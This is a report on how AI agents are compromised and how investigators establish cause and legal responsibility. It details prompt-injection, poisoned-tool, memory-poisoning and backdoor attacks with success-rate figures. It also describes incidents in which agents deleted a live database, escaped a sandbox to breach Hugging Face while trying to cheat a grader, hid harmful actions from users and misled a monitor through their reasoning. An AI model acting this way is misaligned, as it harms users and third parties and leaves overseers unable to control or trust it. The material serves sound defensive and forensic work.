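# Compromised AI agents: establishing what happened and allocating responsibility

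## What a compromised AI agent is, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf over several steps, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. The definition is not settled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, uses much the same description and covers chat assistants connected to other services, agents that browse the open web and agents that write software.

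An AI agent is compromised when an outside party's input causes it to act for that party against the people it serves. An attacker can do this without breaking into any system, by putting instructions in the emails, web pages and documents that agents read as part of their work. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the agent then leaks a file or pays the wrong account, someone has to establish why, and someone has to bear the loss. Agents also do harm without an attacker, and the two kinds of event can look the same from the outside.

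### What the model has in front of it

An agent works in a loop. At each step, a program around the model, called the harness, assembles the context. This is a block of text containing standing instructions from the developer and the deployer, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, whatever those tools have returned, and often notes from earlier sessions. The model produces a continuation of this text. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

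Strangers write much of that text. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In the test scenario, an attacker sends a customer €0.02 and writes instructions in the transfer's description field. Later the customer opens the banking app and makes an ordinary request to see recent transactions. When the assistant fetches the records, the attacker's text enters its context alongside the customer's question, and the assistant can then deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

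SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never treat the visitor's text as part of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model allows no such division, because it has no separate categories of data and instruction and only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The post concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

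Developers try to mark the division by tagging each part of the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and by training models to give some roles priority over others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current methods best-effort heuristics, which nobody can prove will hold. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), a model can misperceive a passage's role despite the tags and give a sentence from a web page the same authority as an order from the user. In the paper's experiments, the degree of this confusion predicted which attacks would succeed.

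Many attacks nonetheless fail, and models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 5: no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that it had trained a separate model to attack those models harder.

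A high score on a fixed test can overstate a model's resistance to prompt injection, because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites 2025 studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Those models are now old, but *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. An investigator in late 2026 therefore has to take injection seriously as a possible cause but cannot presume it.

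### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

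A deputy here is a program with legitimate authority, and it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who does not have it. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the customer who ran it and another from the company, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy asked who was to blame but could not point to a bad line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and also carries the right to write to it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply a right to write to the billing file, which the customer did not have.

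An agent that reads strangers' emails and can also pay bills is in much the same position as the compiler. David C accepts the comparison but argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only make an attack less likely and limit what it achieves. On this view, the worst case to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent handling a stranger's email would then have no access to a payment tool, which would protect the money but also stop the agent from paying a legitimate invoice on its own.

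For payments, *APort Vault* (2026) identifies two places where a bad transfer can be stopped. The model can decline to request it, or a check between the model and the payment tool can decline to execute it. Nearly all published measurements concern the model. To compare the two, the study collected 4,371 attack attempts from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which entrants attacked a live bank run by an agent. It then replayed the attempts against 14 models, with and without a fixed authorisation check in front of the tool. The distinction matters for assigning blame because the developer trains the model to refuse, while the deployer usually decides whether to add a check.

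### An invented case: the accounting service

In this invented case, an accounting service uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. The agent runs on a model from an outside developer. It reads incoming invoices through an email connector from a tool supplier, keeps notes on each client's usual payees, and can send money from clients' accounts without an employee's approval. An email arrives that looks like an ordinary invoice but contains an instruction that a human reader would not see. The agent sends $100,000 of one client's money to a stranger. By the time the client notices, the stranger has emptied the receiving account, and nobody can find the person who sent the email.

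Fraudsters have begun to try this. In October 2026 Sublime Security, an email-security company, reported an invoice-fraud campaign with added instructions for email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers under the names of their own companies' founders or chief executives. Recipients saw a familiar kind of fraud, with a fabricated reply chain and a discount about to expire, but could not see the text meant for the agent. The same month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

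If the accounting service's investigator finds such an email in the mailbox, it is a possible cause of the payment, but the investigator still has to test whether the agent would have paid without it. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) includes a small experiment in which agents operated a cryptocurrency wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each ran the same ten tasks once, six of them with injected instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice that carried a poisoned address, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving funds between networks) planted in some documentation. Twenty runs are too few to estimate how often such attacks work, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. Still, the experiment shows that a hostile invoice can be in an agent's context without affecting what the agent does.

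### The explanations an investigator has to separate

Several other causes could have led to the $100,000 going to the stranger, even with the hidden instruction in the mailbox. Each requires a different repair and directs the client's claim at a different party.

| Explanation | What happened, if it is true | First repair | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's order | An employee, or someone with an employee's password, told the agent to pay | Close the login; limit who can order payments | Whoever gave the order; the service |
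| Injected content | The agent followed the hidden instruction in the email | Keep strangers' text away from payment decisions | The attacker; the service; the developer |
| A poisoned tool | The email connector's code, description or output misdirected the agent | Remove the connector | Whoever altered it; the tool supplier; the service |
| Poisoned memory | An earlier text had planted the stranger's account in the agent's notes | Clean the notes and find the earlier text | The attacker; the service; the developer |
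| A tampered model | Someone had altered the model or its training data | Withdraw the model and restore a clean version | Whoever altered it; the developer |
| Unprompted misbehaviour | The agent made the payment with no attacker behind it | Retrain or restrict the model; warn other deployers | The developer; the service |
| A fault in set-up | The service had entered the wrong account details | Correct the records | The service |

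A user's order and an injection can produce the same payment, but they exploit different weaknesses, so a good score on injection tests is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a dishonest employee. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

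Unprompted misbehaviour is any harmful action that no attacker induced, whether the cause is the agent's training, instructions or set-up. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided against releasing its next Astra model because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An ordinary set-up fault also falls under the definition, but it should have its own line in the table because the deployer can usually fix it in an afternoon, whereas a fault in the model may affect every other customer of the developer.

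A mistaken diagnosis can lead to further losses. Suppose the service blames the email, deletes it and turns the agent back on, but the stranger's account number is actually stored in the agent's notes. The next payment may go to the stranger too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a corrupt memory entry long after the original source is gone. A mistaken diagnosis could also leave the client pursuing an untraceable attacker while the supplier of a defective connector pays nothing.

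More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The hidden instruction may have worked only because the service let the agent pay new recipients without approval, much as the trick with the billing file worked only because Tymshare had widened the compiler's permissions. Investigators may then find both an attack and a careless set-up, and more than one party may bear the loss.

An investigator's role partly determines which explanations they can confirm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. It lists five plausible causes: poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an injection, a model update and a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm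 holds the logs, the prompts and the document store but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can examine the training data. An outside regulator may see only the inputs and outputs, so it reaches its conclusions with less confidence. The firm and the provider hold the best evidence, but they may also have to pay for the incident.

### The parties, and whom the client can sue

The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and decides what it may access, here the accounting service. The users, here the service's employees, give the agent its tasks. The tool supplier provides a connector, plug-in or server that the agent uses. The attacker is whoever planted the misleading material. The injured party is whoever suffers the loss, which at first is the client. One company can hold several of these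 roles, as when a developer also supplies the tools.

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a responsibility shared by these businesses and users. According to its brief, developers still have work to do to defend against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers can restrict access, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs, and the permissions that users grant determine how much damage an agent could do. The Forum's members are developers, and its division of security tasks does not bind a court.

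The client cannot sue the agent, because an AI system, unlike a company, is not a legal person that can own property, make contracts and appear in court. The agent also has no money of its own to pay with. Since the attacker is out of reach, the remaining possible defendants are the accounting service, the developer and the tool supplier, none of which meant the client any harm.

A claim against the service, the developer or the supplier would usually rest on negligence or strict liability. A party is negligent if it owed the injured party a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused harm as a result. Strict liability makes a party answer for harm without proof of carelessness, but only in categories set by law, such as injuries from defective products. To win in negligence, the client would have to show what the defendant should have done differently. A strict-liability claim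 would not require this, but the client would have to show that the agent and a purely financial loss both fall within one of those categories.

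## How agents are taken over through content, tools and memory

What a defendant should have done differently depends on how the attacker took over the agent. An attacker can plant text in something the agent reads, tamper with a tool, write to the agent's memory, go through another agent, or alter the model itself. These routes leave different evidence in the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote, called and received.

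### Web pages, emails and documents

On this route, the attacker controls one piece of content, such as an email or a comment on a web page, and waits for the agent to read it. For example, an attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a single email. Copilot is an office assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

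*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could use an email to extract a company's confidential data through Microsoft's Copilot, without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything. The attacker words the email like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it pass. When the employee later asks Copilot about something at work, Copilot's search brings the email into the context along with internal documents. Copilot follows the email and writes an answer that includes an image, with confidential details in the image's web address. Microsoft had programmed Copilot to remove outside links from its answers, but this missed links written in a less common format. The employee's chat window loads images automatically. It was allowed to load them only from approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list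 would fetch the attacker's address on request, which sent the details out of the company.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. The flaw became public that June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak was therefore a researchers' demonstration, although on a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so an employee would have seen an ordinary answer with what looked like a broken image. A screenshot of the conversation would have been nearly useless to an investigator, who would have needed the email from the mailbox, the record of what Copilot had retrieved, the raw text of the answer with its unusually long image address, and the outgoing web request.

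Two months before the invoice-fraud campaign that Sublime Security found, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

### Poisoned tools

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's supplier writes and the harness places in the context. A dishonest supplier can add instructions to that description. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read a private key file on the user's computer and pass the contents to the tool as an extra input. In another of the company's demonstrations, one tool's description caused the agent to send messages to the attacker when it used a second, trustworthy email tool. A log of tool calls alone would show the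 trustworthy tool sending a message to the wrong address, but no call to the tool whose description caused it. Investigators need the descriptions as they stood at the time of the incident, because a supplier can change them after the user has approved the tool.

An uncompromised tool can also return hostile text, as Bunq's transaction lookup did with the attacker's payment description. The text then appears in the trace as part of the tool's result.

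An attacker can tamper with a tool's code without deceiving the model. In September 2025 Koi Security reported a real attack of this kind through postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Fifteen versions had worked normally, but the next added a line that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The agent had requested the right email to the right person, and its trace would show only that request. The evidence of the copying was in the package's code and the mail service's records.

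The accounting service's email connector could do similar damage by changing the account number on a genuine invoice before the agent read it. The agent would then pay the invoice as it appeared in its context. To detect this, the investigator would compare the email in the mailbox with the text in the trace, and would suspect the connector if the two differed.

Other software on the user's computer can also interfere with an agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make the agent read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had let the agent act without asking, it did so silently. If a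 log recorded only the click, the user would appear to have started the task.

### Poisoned memory

Many assistants keep notes from one session to the next, such as a user's preferences or the contacts for a project. An attacker who gets a sentence into these notes can influence what the assistant does weeks later.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant text in AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made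 code for such buttons was freely available.

These were attempts on real users, but Microsoft did not measure how many succeeded. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The serious harms it described, such as a business owner investing the company's reserves in cryptocurrency because of a poisoned recommendation, were hypothetical.

Because the button fills in the user's own message box, the trace may attribute the instruction to the user. The link, which contains the whole prompt, and the assistant's list of saved memories are better evidence. Microsoft published searches that security teams can run to find such links, but they reach back 30 days at most, and a saved memory can last much longer. In the accounting case, an email from March could have put the stranger's account number into the agent's notes on the client. If the payment went out in June, the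 emails from that day would not explain it.

Deleting the planted entry from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent may have already copied the text into a summary or built it into a routine, and those copies remain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair these summaries and routines or whether the repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

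### Spread from one agent to another

One agent's output is often another agent's input, so an attacker can reach an agent without contacting it directly. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this on email assistants in a laboratory. They wrote an email containing a self-replicating instruction. An assistant stored the email, retrieved it when drafting a later reply, and copied the instruction into that reply together with personal data. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, and the process could repeat.

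Each assistant's trace would cover only its own step. The second victim would see a message from a genuine correspondent whose assistant had also been compromised. To find the first email, an investigator would need records from every organisation in the chain, and some of them might have reasons not to share.

### Tampered training data and weights

An attacker can also change the model itself, either through its training data or by altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The same number worked on models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one had trained on far more text. The researchers deliberately chose a modest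 backdoor that only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than those behind today's leading agents. The experiment does not show that an attacker could use the same method to plant an instruction to pay a stranger.

If someone planted a backdoor in the model, the trace might contain a wrong payment and no hostile content to explain it, which is also how unprompted misbehaviour would appear. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase on an honest invoice. A deployer that runs a downloaded model can check whether its copy matches the published file, but that check would miss a backdoor inserted before publication.

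### How often attacks succeed

One large public measurement comes from a contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Each scenario stopped a conversation partway through a task, and the entrant wrote text to be inserted at one place in the material the agent was about to process. Entrants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters. Since a real attacker would rarely have these advantages, the organisers regard the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

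Those models are now old. Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic now also uses a fixed benchmark that it developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed.

Other researchers have trained or organised AI models to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against GPT-5.6-Terra, then tested it without further training on the more robust GPT-5.6-Sol. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes, could see how close each attempt had come, and had up to 320 attempts between them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got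 hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's own May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Target | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of attempts |
| The same contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of attempts |
| Fixed benchmark (TechFeed) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% on one try, 2.0% within 15 |
| Trained attacker (*Climbing the Hill*) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% on one try, 7.3% within ten |
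| Browser test (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Agent swarm (Kurakin and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% of scenarios within 150 tries, 34% within 320 |
| The same swarm | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% of scenarios within 320 tries |

The rows cannot be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in their tasks and in what they count, but they do show how much the results depend on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries when the attacking swarm ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, and 87% of attacks when the swarm ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. In *Climbing the Hill*, further training against GPT-5.6-Terra raised the attacker's success rate within ten tries from 6.1% to 45.0%. The researchers could not afford to repeat that training against GPT-5.6-Sol, so the table's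 figure for that model comes from an attacker that had not been trained against it.

The swarm results may overstate the danger to a bank account. The target actions were harmless ones unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring booking, and a model might refuse to make an unexplained payment. Google's external filters were also turned off. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those filters on, a similar attack still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. A stranger who emails an accounting service gets much less feedback than the swarm did, but can practise beforehand on the same model if it is publicly available.

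A newer model is not necessarily more resistant to attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that mostly covers older and smaller models, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% of runs against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

A low success rate is also weak evidence about whether an injection caused a particular payment. The investigator starts with a payment that has already gone wrong, and an attacker may have sent the same email to thousands of agents. A failed repetition doesn't rule out the email as the cause either, because some successful attacks failed when the contest's organisers re-ran them on the same models.

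### How often the agent hides the takeover

In one contest scenario, a shopping assistant posted a one-star review and told the user it had posted the five-star review the user wanted. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to both take the harmful action and conceal it in its final reply. A program checked for the action, and an AI judge checked for the concealment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and about 24% of those cases passed. Robust models were not consistently worse at concealment. Among the stronger performers, the share that passed ranged from 24% to 46%.

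Entrants had to write attacks that produced concealment, so these shares do not measure an agent's own tendency to hide things. The shares may also be too high, because entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging and had little reason to submit one in which the agent disclosed the harmful action. Even so, a reassuring reply is weak evidence that nothing happened. The harmful action usually remains in the agent's tool history, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these histories are too long and complex for most users to check.

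### Whether anyone can remove the weakness

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk. Kurakin and colleagues call the problem "quite far from solved".

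The Decoder's more hopeful headline, that Claude Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, is based on Anthropic's tests of its own software. The swarm did not attack Claude, so Opus 5 might have resisted it, but Gemini 4 Argon also had a perfect record until a stronger attacker targeted it.

### What each party could have done

If some injections will always get through, the deployer's main task is to limit what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a rule of thumb, known as the "lethal trifecta", that an agent is especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One proposal is never to allow all three at once. The accounting service's agent met all three conditions. If the service had let it pay only recipients an employee had already approved, the payment ordered by the hidden instruction would have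 been rejected.

The service could instead have required an employee to confirm large payments. The Forum warns that people may click through such requests without reading them. An employee has a fair chance of noticing a problem if the approval screen highlights that the recipient is new and the amount is $100,000, but probably not if the screen appears fifty times a day.

The developer can train the model to resist attacks and add filters around it. For Opus 4.8, added safeguards provided most of the protection, so a deployer that connects the model to its own harness without them may get much less protection than the headline figures suggest. Developers can also separate trusted from untrusted text in the software around the model. A design called CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads any outside material. It then tracks where each piece of data came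 from and blocks uses that break a fixed policy. An email could no longer add a payment that nobody had requested, but it could supply a false account number for one the user did request, so the service would still need its list of approved recipients.

Tool suppliers can protect their publishing accounts and tell customers when a tool's description or code changes. Some developers offer directories of vetted tools, and deployers can test other tools in an isolated environment first. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp were harmless, so a single inspection would not have been enough, and someone would have had to check the sixteenth before installing it.

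## Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse its tools even when nobody has tampered with anything it reads, and its own account of its reasons may be wrong. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) therefore rates each incident twice, once for confidence that an AI agent performed the acts and once for confidence about why. It rates an explanation highly only if a controlled comparison or an independent source supports it.

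The review covers 18 incidents from 2026, sorted into 16 groups. It rates most groups high on who acted but only one high on why, and that one is an economics experiment on pricing agents. Companies chose to disclose most of the incidents, so the review cannot show how common such behaviour is.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them.

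In a post on X quoted by The Daily WTF, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, writes that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage volumes. The agent used the token to delete the volume that held the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were also lost and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

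The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent requested the deletion but explains that the backups only appeared to be gone and that Railway recovered all the data. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had used a different interface, which deleted volumes immediately, and Railway has since added the same delay there. The token gave the agent the widest access Railway offers, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious.

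Both companies agree that the agent sent the request. Railway's system handled it like any request from a customer's own scripts, so Railway's logs alone might not have shown that an agent was involved. The reason for the deletion is much less certain. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but a hosting company sees only the requests it receives, not the reasoning behind them.

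An investigator can still establish that excessive permissions were a cause. A token limited to managing domains could not have deleted the volume, whatever caused the model to attempt it, and a 48-hour delay on deletions would have let PocketOS undo this one.

### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the safeguards in its products and was running the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Some agents escaped and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing them. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, and agents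 running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on June 27 led responders to the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By July 5 the agents' activity had crashed the service, and responders found signs that someone had gained administrator access to it. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

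Hugging Face also missed a chance to respond sooner because, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, its security software connected the first signs of the intrusion but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the on-call team. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous agent had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them. As far as the company knew then, the intruder could have been a criminal's agent.

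OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 19 an alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which its staff did not yet connect with the break-in. On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the files were stored. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

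OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on the test as a main cause. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it. The company says this may have contributed to the intrusion.

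The agents' exact aim is disputed. Hugging Face concluded that they expected to find the test's solutions on its systems. OpenAI found that most already had the right answer, but that their written reasoning described a grader that would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents most often joined in out of curiosity about the scorer and in the hope of tricking it.

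All three accounts concern the test, and none involves a plan to damage Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A cautious human intruder might do the same, so this is weak evidence of the agent's purpose.

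Messages from other agents also changed what some agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. The "GO" message worked much like an injected instruction, but no outsider wrote it, so this was unprompted misbehaviour and not a compromise. An investigator who had only the first agent's trace could easily have mistaken the message for an attack.

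When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Several parts of the test set-up changed at once, so the comparison does not show which changes caused the drop. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

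### Anthropic's revised explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports the findings. In each incident, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

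Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning. Anthropic had reached two victims by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

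Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models had acted on a false belief that Anthropic's own prompt had given them. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often described real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) still blamed the operational failure but added two faults in the models. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It still held that the incidents would not have happened if the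 tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

To test the July explanation, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. If an honest mistake had caused Mythos 5 to publish the package, signs that the internet was real should have discouraged it. Adding such signs just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of re-runs in which it reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Bluntly telling the model that the system was on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, although in 22% of re-runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do it. The false belief may therefore have contributed to the behaviour, but it does not explain it by itself.

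Permission made more difference to Opus 4.7. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing a long-established business. The figure fell to about 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the figure to zero. This suggests that the lack of limits in the prompt was an important cause of that incident.

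The July report presented the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. But the model's intended target had shut down partway through the task, and the model had no penalty-free way to abandon it. When Anthropic offered one, the model took it every time within four turns of losing the target.

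A fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed, shows the same problem more plainly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's re-runs were limited because they began partway through, sometimes with harmful actions already in the record, and another Claude model simulated the tool responses. The company did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its training, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September, while its finding about who had acted stayed the same.

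A model's stated reasons can mislead automated reviewers as well as people. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

### What "the agent did it by itself" can mean

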